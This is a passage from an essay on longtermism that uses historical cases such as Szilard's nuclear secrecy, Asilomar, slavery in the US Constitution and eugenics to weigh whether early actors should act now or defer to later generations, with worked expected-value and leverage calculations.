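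The institute's founders had considered AI, since Drexler's book also warned about thinking machines. If they made a mistake, it was about which of two possible technologies deserved more attention. It is also too early to be sure that nanotechnology won't matter.

### Szilard's attempt to keep a secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard is the usual example of someone who saw a danger coming. In 1933, after fleeing Germany for England, he began to think about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a particle splits or transforms an atom, releasing more than one new particle to set off further reactions. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the Soviet physicist Lev Landau is the only other person known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction before 1939.

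*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard. MIRI works on risks from AI and wanted to know whether the story about him was accurate. Grace found that he made several important predictions that were correct. He expected that a chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs might be critical in the conflict with Germany.

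Szilard was less successful at doing something about the danger. He patented the chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before anyone built an atomic bomb, and the British government agreed to keep the patent secret. It isn't clear whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and MIRI concludes that the patent did neither. In 1935, he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only within England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists were cool towards him because they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, suspected that he wanted the patent to make money, and disliked secrecy in science. They were right that the versions he was then considering wouldn't work.

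News of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, reached the United States in January 1939. Within about a week, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, recognised the possibility of a chain reaction, as did Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California. Szilard, who was now in New York, urged Fermi to keep quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the danger was real and taking precautions.

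Szilard and a few friends still nearly succeeded. By early April, they had persuaded the Columbia group to delay its papers, won over a laboratory in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal, and been promised support by leading physicists in Britain. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could work but agreed to it. The French team refused, and on 22 April it published its estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

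Weart gives several reasons for the French refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. His team feared that competitors would publish first and that it would then have trouble raising money for research on nuclear power. The request seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. The French had also read a mistaken news report that an American team had already announced the French team's main result, so they thought it was no longer secret.

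Ignorance did play a part. The French, like Fermi and Bohr, thought that a bomb would be many years away because they pictured one with tons of natural uranium. No one had yet seriously considered separating out enough of the rare form, uranium-235, and no one had discovered plutonium. But Szilard took the possibility of a bomb seriously without knowing about either route. A better theory would also not have removed the rivalry and distrust that defeated his plan.

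Szilard's later efforts at secrecy had more effect. In 1940, he urged Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret after a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to. German scientists measured the same quantity incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient amounts. Szilard also persuaded a physicist at Princeton to hold back a paper that suggested a route to plutonium. By that summer, a committee of physicists was censoring all American research on fission, without government help.

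MIRI judges that Szilard's work probably slowed the German bomb project in expectation, though this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons. It is similarly cautious about the letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The letter led to a government committee, which does not seem to have caused the later rush to build the bomb. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. Its head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to the scientists, and the programme sped up only after an Australian physicist, Mark Oliphant, flew to the United States to find out what had happened.

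After the bomb existed, Szilard and other scientists tried and largely failed to influence its use against Japan and the spread of nuclear weapons. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis explain this failure by arguing that the scientists did not hold the positions from which such decisions are made. In *The scientists the statesmen and the bomb*, a review of their study, the reviewer accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with, but isn't fully convinced that they must become the decision-makers. Either way, later physicists would have had the same trouble with politicians, despite knowing more physics.

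### Precautions against a danger that wasn't there

The Asilomar conference of 1975 was almost the opposite of Szilard's case, because the scientists got nearly everyone to cooperate against a danger that turned out to be very small. They were worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA associated with *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg decided not to put the result into living bacteria after a colleague suggested that it might spread cancer.

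In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone complied. The Asilomar conference met the following February, ended the pause, and recommended safety rules based on each experiment's risk and a ban on the most dangerous experiments. The main American funder of medical research made the rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 the rules placed few limits on this research.

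The scientists were not necessarily foolish. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 5 percent may have good reason to take precautions, even though the disaster probably won't happen. Grace finds that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. Some objected at the time, including James Watson, who signed the letter calling for a pause and then changed his mind.

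It is less clear whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that better precautions halve the chance. The rules would then prevent half the harm if the organisms caused stomach aches, but would delay disaster by only about a month if a single escape could destroy civilisation. The conference also relied on a weakened strain of *E. coli* that scientists believed could not survive outside the laboratory, but the strain turned out to be hardier than they thought.

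Rapid progress had attracted scientists from other fields who had never learned to handle dangerous microbes. Asilomar forced them to learn, and this was its most useful result, though it had little to do with recombinant DNA. When a forecast is uncertain, a precaution with benefits of its own is a better choice, just as Mill's plan to pay off the debt was better than rationing coal.

Asilomar provides little evidence about foresight over long periods. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they had enough to do with experiments that were already possible. They deliberately excluded human genetic engineering and military uses from the agenda, although one working group recommended a treaty against biological weapons made with the new methods. Some participants also wanted to continue their experiments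 and avoid government regulation.

Their narrow focus had lasting effects. The Asilomar conference set rules for the experiments its members wanted to do, and later scientists inherited a way of thinking that didn't fit other uses. In *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an organiser of a discussion at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting writes that this thinking equated safety with physical containment. That works for a microbe in a laboratory, but not for a genetically modified crop meant for planting outdoors.

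### The American founders

MacAskill allows that some of the founders of the United States, unlike most people at influential moments, may have understood that their moment was influential. Adams expected American institutions to last for thousands of years, so he thought it vital that they begin right. The hunter-gatherer in MacAskill's example lacked this kind of awareness. Adams was in London when delegates wrote the Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787, so he wasn't responsible for their bargain over slavery.

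The delegates to the Constitutional Convention prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause until then. They counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting House seats, which gave slave states more power, and they required free states to return people who had escaped. George Mason of Virginia, who himself enslaved many people, warned the convention that slavery would bring disaster on the nation, but delegates from South Carolina and Georgia made it clear that their states would not join if the Constitution stopped the slave trade.

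Slavery lasted until 1865, when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Some of the founders' other choices have proved even harder to reverse. Every state still has two senators, whatever its population, and under the Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

Early action entrenched something terrible here, but the case is weaker support for the strong version of the objection than it seems, because the delegates could have done better with the knowledge they had. Self-interest and the wish for a union mattered more than ignorance of the facts. Refusing to write a constitution would not have freed anyone, since the Articles of Confederation, already in force, left slavery to the states.

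### How much can we learn from chosen cases?

Historians and philosophers picked these cases knowing how they turned out. MIRI looked into Szilard because people already cited him as a success. Grace examined whether Asilomar shared the features that seemed to make current AI safety work unlikely to succeed, such as a novel danger, little feedback and a long wait before the danger arrives. Asilomar shared several of these features but not the long wait, so it can't show that people can prepare well for something decades away.

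The choice of cases could easily give a false impression of how often warnings are right. Suppose experts issue 100 serious warnings in a century and 10 prove correct. If historians write about all 10 but only 10 of the false alarms, half the warnings in their books will be correct, though only one in ten was overall. Overlooking correct warnings would have the opposite effect, making warnings seem right less often than they are. This is especially likely if people acted so effectively that the danger never became visible.

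MacAskill has the impression that people tend to exaggerate the dangers of new technology. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he lists past fears about nuclear power, genetically modified crops, trains, bicycles, many modern drugs, and horse manure overwhelming cities. These examples mix public alarm with expert judgement, and most did not concern human survival. He calls them anecdotes and asks for a thorough study of how often people overreact and underreact to new technologies.

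A study of how well earlier people judged long-term dangers would need many forecasts that gave probabilities and dates before anyone knew the outcome. Open Philanthropy's review collects forecasts about AI, but predicting when a machine will arrive is different from predicting how much harm it will do. Good's 1959 guess is useful because he gave a range that we can check. A general warning that machines might one day take control is much harder to score, even if it was more important.

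## Do later people have better values, and should earlier people defer to them?

Jevons was wrong about coal because he couldn't foresee what would replace it, and later events corrected the mistake. But information alone does not correct someone who wants the wrong thing. Premise 3 of the objection, that early actors have cruder values, is also harder to test than the premise about knowledge, because we have to use our own values to judge old ones, whereas we can check an old belief about witches by experiment.

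### Why later values might be better

Parfit gave a hopeful answer at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that belief in God had prevented people from reasoning freely about morality, and that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage because open disbelief by a majority was recent and still incomplete. He thought nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about ethics, as they do in mathematics, but that it was reasonable to have high hopes.

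MacAskill shares the hope but points out that it is in tension with Parfit's claim that we live at the hinge of history. If ethics has barely begun, later people should be able to use resources much better than we can, and our time is less influential.

Some branches of moral philosophy are young. Population ethics dates from the 1980s. According to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, philosophers first seriously discussed how to compare infinite amounts of value in the early 1990s. They took up moral uncertainty, or how to act when unsure which moral view is right, only in 2000, and gave it little attention for another decade. So we can expect philosophers to learn more about these questions, though it is less certain that their answers will reach the people who control governments and fortunes.

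Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. Almost every other society has tortured prisoners, fought needless wars or oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right. Williams suspects that many of the wrongdoers sincerely thought they were acting well. The Romans, for example, prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they still kept slaves and crucified people.

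Williams adds that we might be wrong about many issues, such as animals, prisons, abortion, world poverty and what we owe to future generations. If we are 95 percent confident about each of 15 independent issues, the chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 percent. The chance would be 95 percent if we were either right about all 15 or wrong about all 15, and only 25 percent if no two of the errors could occur together. Williams thinks that a full list would be much longer than 15 and that many of the errors do exclude each other, since we can't, for example, punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

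These arguments are stronger evidence of our own errors than of our successors' wisdom. If every society so far has had terrible blind spots, the next one will probably have them too. A donor who wants to defer also has to argue that later blind spots will be smaller. Williams thinks there has been real progress, and he expects that the first generation to get everything right will have parents who got nearly everything right.

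He also rejects the advice to do as little as possible. A society that tried to minimise its effect on the world might avoid some wrongs, but it would neglect its duties to help people, and its children would know no more than their parents. This is a good reply to the strong version of the objection, at least for anyone who thinks we have such duties.

### Should a Victorian donor have passed her money on?

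In a 2019 post, MacAskill asks what a Victorian who cared about the far future should have done. She would have understood very little about how to improve it, even by her own standards. We would do better, but we would aim at different things. Whether she should have trusted us with her money depends partly on what moral judgements are.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. If the Victorian is a realist and expects later people to know more moral truths, she has reason to pass her money on to them, even if she can't see what is wrong with her present views. She would be treating later moralists as she treats later doctors. Williams also assumes realism, because a society can't be unknowingly guilty if its own opinions settle what is right.

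On a simple subjectivist view, one outcome is better than another for an earlier donor if and only if she now prefers it. Our greater skill then helps her only to the extent that we share her aims. Suppose she has a 30 percent chance of achieving her aims if she spends her money now, and values success at 1. If she passes the money on to us, we have an 80 percent chance of achieving our aims, which she values at *s*. Passing it on is worth 0.8*s* to her, which is more than 0.3 only if *s* is above 0.375. If she thinks a secular society in which women vote is a quarter as good as her ideal, she should spend the money herself.

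She might also endow a foundation to promote Victorian values, as MacAskill suggests. Her trustees might have an 80 percent chance of success if they stayed faithful to her aims, and do nothing she valued if they didn't. In that case, the foundation would be better than acting now if the chance of their staying faithful was above 37.5 percent.

More sophisticated subjectivists hold that what is good is what a person would want after reflecting with full information and no errors of reasoning. In 2019, MacAskill thought that this view, like realism, favoured passing resources on. But it does so less directly, because our values matter to the Victorian only as evidence of what she would have concluded herself. She should therefore want to know why we disagree with her. If people came to support women's education because women went to university and did well, she would probably have changed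 her mind too, but she would learn almost nothing from our opinion if a conqueror had rewritten the schoolbooks.

MacAskill's later work gives a sophisticated subjectivist less reason to defer than the 2019 post did. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, points out that reflection requires choices about how much weight to give first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to move from one's starting views. If people make these choices for themselves, there is little reason to expect them to reach the same views. If there were a single correct way to make them, subjectivists would have to accept the kind of objective standard they set out to avoid. A sophisticated subjectivist can therefore trust her successors to correct factual mistakes and contradictions, but not to share the values that remain after those corrections.

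### Eugenics

The eugenics movement is the best-known example of people who cared about distant generations and did great harm. The English scientist Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted to improve the inherited qualities of future generations by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. By the 1920s, the movement's supporters included socialists, conservatives, feminists and many leading biologists.

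Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty other states followed. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws, roughly a third of them in California. In 1927, the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, whom the state called feeble-minded. Historians later found good evidence that she had no intellectual disability. Her daughter, whom officials had also judged defective as a baby, made her school's honour roll.

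Germany passed its own law in July 1933, and doctors there sterilised about 400,000 people. In 1939 the Nazi regime also began to murder disabled patients, and it had killed at least 200,000 by the end of the war.

Eugenicists wrongly treated poverty, crime and low intelligence as simple inherited traits. Sterilisation often achieves very little even against a condition that is inherited in a simple way. Suppose a recessive condition, which appears only in people who inherit the gene from both parents, affects one person in 10,000. About one person in 50 then carries the gene without having the condition, so sterilising every affected person in every generation would take about 41 generations, or a thousand years, to halve the number of cases. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, but sterilisation laws continued to spread.

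Better science would have removed most of the case for sterilisation, but the German law also covered Huntington's disease, which an affected parent passes on to about half their children. Respect for consent would have prevented every compulsory operation, whatever the genetics. The movement's bad values therefore mattered more than its bad science, and its history supports premise 3 more than premise 2.

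Eugenics also supports the strong version of the objection better than the factual mistakes of 1600 do, because the eugenicists were systematically misled and their power made things worse. But people remember eugenics because it was terrible, while the reformers who built sewers and public schools, who also worked for later generations, rarely appear in arguments about the dangers of long-term thinking. The victims of eugenics were mostly people alive at the time, and the movement had almost no effect on the distant generations it meant to help. A rule against violating living people's rights for speculative future benefits would have prevented the harm and still allowed reforms like sewers.

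Some of the eugenicists' contemporaries opposed eugenics using values they already had. The writer G. K. Chesterton published a book against it in 1922, Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930, and the House of Commons rejected even a bill for voluntary sterilisation in 1931. Chesterton and the Pope relied on Christian ideas much older than the eugenics movement, which counts somewhat against Parfit's view that religion mainly held moral reasoning back.

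### When successors change course

Value drift is a gradual change in the aims of a person, an institution or a society. If a donor left money in 1860 for the improvement of mankind, the trustees might well have been funding eugenics by 1920. Values can also worsen quickly. In 1932, Prussian officials drafted a sterilisation law that required consent, and a year later Hitler's government passed one that allowed sterilisation without it.

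When Galton died in 1911, he left about £45,000 to the University of London for a professorship of eugenics. Lionel Penrose, who took the post in 1945, was a critic of eugenics, and in 1963 it became a professorship of human genetics. Galton would probably have thought that his successors had betrayed him. Most of us think they improved on his wishes, so whether the change was a loss or a gain depends on whose values we use.

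A donor who is unsure whether values will improve or worsen needs more than a slight expectation of improvement to justify passing her money to successors. Suppose she can do 1 unit of good now, while successors with better values would do 2 units of good and successors with worse values would do 1 unit of harm. If the chance of improvement is *p*, passing the money on has an expected value of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which exceeds the 1 unit she can do now only if *p* is above two-thirds.

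Over the past few centuries, people have abolished slavery almost everywhere and extended rights to women and minorities, but this progress may not justify that much confidence in later people's values. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that we seem to have done better than average, and that if history ran again we might easily lack abolition, feminism, liberalism or democracy. When the host asked whether another thousand years might then undo our good luck, MacAskill answered that moral change is not generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe.

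Whether values keep improving depends on why they improved. Forethought describes several possible explanations. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. Industrial economies may have rewarded liberal values, which could then lose their advantage once AI does most of the work. Or trade and the fear of war may have pushed countries to conform. None of these explanations implies that values will continue to improve.

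Even where values have improved, the improvement may have depended on wronged people being able to fight for their rights. They often won those rights by protesting, striking and organising, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do. This is a serious problem for longtermists, because most of those they want to help have not been born. By many people's standards, the treatment of farm animals has already become much worse. There were no factory farms in 1900, and by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

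### What later approval can tell us

If later people approve of what an early actor did, this may show only that she passed her values on to them, not that her values were right. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined an extreme case, an age whose people could make their descendants whatever they pleased. The descendants might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have decided in advance how they would use them, so the descendants' approval would be nearly worthless as evidence that their ancestors had the right values.

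Suppose, for example, that we are 50 percent confident that a country's founders had good values. If its schools teach every child to admire them, perhaps 95 percent of later citizens will approve of the founders if their values were good, and 90 percent if they were bad. Learning that one randomly chosen citizen approves then raises our confidence to only about 51 percent. If citizens had instead formed their opinions independently, and 80 percent would approve of good founders but only 20 percent of bad ones, the same approval would raise our confidence to 80 percent.

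Disapproval can be stronger evidence than approval. In the country whose schools teach admiration for the founders, 5 percent of citizens would reject good founders and 10 percent would reject bad ones, so one citizen's rejection raises the chance that the founders were bad to about 67 percent. A donor who wants honest judges should therefore avoid shaping them, and should pay special attention when they reject what she taught them.

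The same problem affects our own judgement of the past. Forethought observes that modern values have shaped us, so we would naturally think them better than older ones whatever had happened. If the eugenicists had won, their descendants might now cite sterilisation laws as evidence of moral progress. This doesn't show that our condemnation of them is mistaken, but the case against them has to rest on reasons, such as what they did to Carrie Buck, and not on the fact that opinion later turned against them.

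Lewis himself did not think later people were the proper judges. He defended a traditional morality that he believed many civilisations shared, and thought real moral advances had to develop from within it. In his view, a planner who steps outside that tradition has only her own impulses to guide her. Anyone who accepts this has as much reason to defer to earlier generations as to later ones.

### The long reflection

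Some longtermists would rather postpone the choice of values than make it themselves or hand it to the next generation. They propose a long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then spends a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. If humanity could last a billion years, that would be the same share of its lifespan as about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

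Deferring to later people is attractive because it requires early actors only to protect the conditions in which later people can find better values, not to have the right values themselves. MacAskill wanted to leave as much open as possible and to commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge, empathy and cooperation. He thought it would be reckless to tell very intelligent machines to find out what is right and do it. Instead, he thought the machines should offer arguments and people should decide, at least at first.

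Critics reply that choosing this procedure is already a moral commitment. One example is its order, which puts survival first and ethics later. In an essay that MichaelA quotes, Lukas Gloor argues that this order suits people who hope for a wonderful future better than people who give priority to preventing terrible outcomes, especially suffering. Wise and compassionate descendants would avoid most of the horrors anyway. The danger comes mainly from futures that such descendants don't control, and making extinction less likely does little to prevent those. Gloor grants that leaving choices open still has some value.

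The procedure also needs rules about which changes count as improvement. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* favours reason, reflection and empathy, and says that growing faster or having more children doesn't make a society morally better. Many people would agree, but that is a moral view, and the long reflection would have to build it in from the start.

Someone would also have to enforce the rules. Hanson (2021) calls the proposal "spectacularly bad" in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. In a later review on Overcoming Bias, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that any power strong enough to promote a long reflection or limit competition between nations might end up fixing everyone's values itself. MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem in his book as the "lock-in paradox", in which we may need to make some institutions permanent to prevent a worse and more complete value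 lock-in. Crooked Timber objects that nobody has asked MacAskill and his movement to legislate for humanity.

Even with good rulers, reflection might not lead to agreement. People agree today on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare present moral views to people who have walked ten metres from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together, but after a hundred miles they will be far apart. Even if moral realism is true, people might still disagree in practice, because they might learn the moral truth and not care, or avoid learning it because they suspect it would be demanding.

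Forethought places more hope in compromise. If most people want a familiar kind of good society and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could have our galaxy and the minority could have the rest of the reachable universe. Each group might then get nearly everything it wants. Arguments like these led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value if we survive. In 2022 he put it at less than 1 percent of what is possible, and he now says 5 to 10 percent. If bargaining can do this much, early actors have less need to find successors with the right values and more reason to keep any group from dictating to the others.

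MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes that we aim for an intermediate state from which society could reach an excellent future, without deciding in advance what that future is. A teenager can likewise see the point of a good education before she knows what career she wants. *Viatopia* supports this approach partly by predicting that any utopia we designed would look abhorrent to our "more-enlightened descendants". But it assumes they will be more enlightened, which is the point in dispute, and their disgust alone would show only that values had changed.

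Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, doubts that more time to think would be enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that humans are bad at philosophy, overconfident about it, easy to manipulate and preoccupied with status, and that these flaws could make a long reflection go badly wrong. He hopes that people have somehow made moral progress over thousands of years and may continue to do so if nobody gains the power to stop them. Ord, who helped to popularise the long reflection, replied that he largely agrees and sees correcting these flaws as part of it. He is wary of making the process too formal, in case it gets stuck. Another reader pointed out that even a slow, open process is one choice among many, and that the order in which people meet new ideas could change the conclusions they reach.

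Early people can't avoid every such commitment, but they can make some much easier to undo than others. Williams recommends that we learn faster and keep society flexible, while admitting that drastic measures to speed up progress might be among our mistakes. He contrasts the Corwin Amendment with sunset clauses. Congress passed the amendment in 1861, but too few states ratified it. It would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless people who have lived under it renew it. Lawmakers who use one still impose their values for a time, but their successors can reject those values by letting the law expire.

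## Can greater leverage make up for poorer knowledge?

An early actor can accept that her successors will know more, and perhaps want better things, and still argue that she should act first. If her money or labour affects the future far more than theirs will, she can be wrong more often and still do as much good. Shulman made this argument in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, basing it mainly on how a field changes as more people join it.

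### The first people in a field

People in a new field usually do the easiest useful work first, so later arrivals add less. Shulman therefore preferred founding a field to enlarging it, and preferred 1960 over today as a time to work on long-run dangers. He meant the comparison in expectation, without hindsight about which dangers would matter.

He compared the situation to financial markets, where an asset offers unusually high returns only until most investors agree that it is valuable. He wrote that if everyone already had the right values and knew how to improve the world, extra resources for the long-term future would be "gilding the lily".

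In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a way to estimate this advantage. He argues that returns in a research field should be roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the total work yields about the same benefit. He assumes that the hardest problems take hundreds or thousands of times as much work as the easiest, that harder problems are neither more nor less valuable on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Under these assumptions, the good done by one more year of work is inversely proportional to the work already done. A researcher who joins after 100 person-years of work does about a hundred times as much good as one who joins after 10,000.

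The advantage doesn't disappear if the early researchers know nothing about which problems are easy or valuable. Cotton-Barratt also models this case, in which people work equally on all the problems at once. In one example, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. The first 200 units of work solve 16 problems, while the next 800 solve only 42 more. After those 1,000 units, one more unit achieves about a quarter of what it would have achieved after the first 200.

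People can also start on a problem too early to make much progress. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic rule may fail near the beginning or end of a field. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of teleportation, which nobody knows how to begin working on. MacAskill expected returns to follow an S-shaped curve in general, because most projects have fixed costs and economies of scale. On such a curve, the first few people achieve little, the next few achieve a lot, and returns fall after that. When the novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines might come to rule over people, almost nobody else was working on the subject. But he had no computers to study, and he proposed destroying every machine, though he may not have meant it seriously.

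MacAskill agreed with Shulman that founding fields is valuable, but added that we should expect more new fields to found in the future. A donor who missed the chance to found AI safety can save her money and found a field that nobody has thought of yet. This weakens Shulman's argument but doesn't defeat it, because if the number of people who care about the long-term future keeps growing, as Shulman expected, each founder of a new field will have less time before many others join.

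### What raises and lowers influence

MacAskill called Shulman's comment "really important" and said he should have included these considerations in his post. He then listed what determines how much influence a unit of resources has. Two factors raise it:

- the availability of pivotal moments that a person can affect, and how much depends on them
- knowledge of how to improve the long-run future

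Three factors lower it:

- the size of the population
- the amount that people already spend on long-term influence
- the chance that an earlier event has already settled the outcome

The last three factors mostly favour early people, while knowledge favours later people. But a small population can't compensate for a complete lack of knowledge or of pivotal moments. Suppose, as MacAskill did, that we are no better than a "dart-throwing chimp" at improving the long-run future until we have computers the size of solar systems. The most influential people would then live in a very large civilisation, even though they would share control with many others.

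Shulman answered that he was comparing eras by their expected influence. The chance of a decisive event might be a few hundred or a few thousand times higher in one era than another, but populations could differ by much more. A civilisation spreading between galaxies might have billions of times as many people as one settling the solar system. The later era could still turn out to be more influential, just as a lottery ticket can win despite being a poor investment.

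This is a good answer if the worst that ignorance can do is make our efforts useless. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that we are no better than the chimp. This cuts the expected value of acting now by 90 percent, but someone with a thousand times her successors' leverage would still expect to achieve far more than they would. Greater leverage may not make up for ignorance if our efforts could also make the future worse.

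MacAskill thought the best time to act would be one when people knew a great deal but cared very little about the long-run future. Some people would still have to care, or nobody would be there to receive the resources and use them well. He compared a longtermist at such a time to someone who gets extraordinary pleasure from bread and potatoes, and so gets far more out of an ordinary salary than other people do. For the same reason, he found it easier to believe that we could have an extraordinary impact because we care about something others neglect than because we have greater insight. He called low but not zero concern a "pretty good" reason to think the present is influential, and said he had left it out of his post.

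As a simple example of how knowledge and neglect combine, suppose that a person's expected contribution equals her chance of making the right choice divided by the number of people working on the same problem.

- Today, 10 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right, so each contributes 0.06.
- A century from now, 1,000 people each have an 80 percent chance, so each contributes 0.0008.
- A century after that, almost everyone has lost interest, and 10 people each have an 80 percent chance, so each contributes 0.08.

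Acting today is much better than acting in the crowded century, as Shulman argued, but acting in the neglectful century would be better still. MacAskill imagined a similar case when he wrote that in 150 years, effective altruism and its largest funder might be "dust", and anyone who had saved for that time could have an outsized effect. But whatever made everyone else stop caring might also have affected the people managing the savings.

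### Wasted effort and harm

In MacAskill's case for passing resources on, an early actor has a 60 percent chance of using them well, a successor has an 80 percent chance, and both have the same leverage. Suppose instead that the early actor has *L* times the successor's leverage. If a wrong choice only wastes the resources, the expected value of acting early is 0.6*L* and the expected value of passing them on is 0.8. Acting early is better if *L* is more than 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33, so a third more leverage is enough to make up for the early actor's poorer judgement.

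Now suppose a wrong choice does as much harm as a right choice does good. The expected value is then *L*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the chance of being right. This is 0.2*L* for the early actor and 0.6 for her successor, so the early actor needs more than three times her successor's leverage. If her chance of being right is 0.5 or less, no amount of leverage is enough.

A wrong choice might do more or less harm than a right choice does good. If the probability of choosing correctly is *p*, and a wrong choice does *h* units of harm for each unit of good that a right choice would do, the expected value per unit of leverage is *p* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

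| Harm from a wrong choice (*h*) | Early actor, *p* = 0.6 | Successor, *p* = 0.8 | Leverage ratio at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | none |

As an actor's knowledge gets poorer, the leverage she needs to compensate rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time gains nothing on average by acting if her mistakes do one and a half times as much harm as her successes do good.

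The difference is even clearer when the early actor has a lot of leverage. Suppose she has a hundred times as much as her successor, the same advantage that the logarithmic rule gave the earlier researcher. If her mistakes are only wasteful, she should act as long as her chance of being right is above 0.8 percent. If they are as harmful as her successes are good, her chance must be above 50.3 percent. Raising her leverage to a million times her successor's would bring the second figure closer to 50 percent but never below it. So once her advantage is large, its exact size hardly matters, and the argument depends on whether her mistakes do harm and whether she is right often enough to outweigh them.

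A donor can also split her money between now and later. Shulman noted that if returns to spending are logarithmic within each period, a period that is ten times as influential should get ten times as much money, rather than all of it. In MacAskill's example, with equal leverage and no interest on savings, she would spend about 43 percent now if mistakes only waste money, and 25 percent if they do as much harm as successes do good. If returns are S-shaped, as MacAskill expected, she should concentrate her spending more, because a small sum might not get a project started.

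### Why founders can do more damage

Shulman's reply is strongest when few other people are working on a problem, but that is also when the danger of doing harm is greatest. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* points out that the more neglected an area is, the more a newcomer affects its course, for better or worse. It contrasts this with work whose downside is limited, such as trying to write a great novel. A writer who fails loses a few years but doesn't make it harder for other people to write good novels.

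Early actors can also set a field back. According to 80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018), the first people to work on a problem have a disproportionate effect on the field's reputation and on whether others join. They also make early decisions that may shape the field for a long time. If a founder makes exaggerated predictions, able scientists might avoid the subject for twenty years. Shulman's argument includes the researchers a good founder attracts, so it should also include those a bad founder drives away.

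Dalton and Vollmer, in *How to avoid accidentally having a negative impact with your project*, add that it matters who would otherwise have been first. The first person to speak publicly about safe AI development, for instance, may have her own reputation tied to the idea and may influence how others discuss it. If someone worse would have taken her place, she can do a lot of good by getting there first. Suppose that a success is worth 1 and a mistake −1, and that she would be right 45 percent of the time and her rival only 30 percent. Her expected value is −0.1 and her rival's is −0.4, so she improves matters by stepping in, although it seems that she should stay out if nobody else would act. This is a real exception to the strong version of the objection, but it is also an easy excuse, because most people think they would do a better job than their rivals.

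Conditions that increase leverage may also worsen judgement. In his chapter, MacAskill argues that rapid technological progress makes us more likely to invent something decisive soon. But it also makes long-term plans less reliable, because a planner must predict technological changes that may be inherently unpredictable. In the symmetrical example, if faster change doubles an early actor's leverage but lowers her chance of being right from 60 to 54 percent, her expected value falls from 0.2 to 0.16.

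### Which kind of mistake is common?

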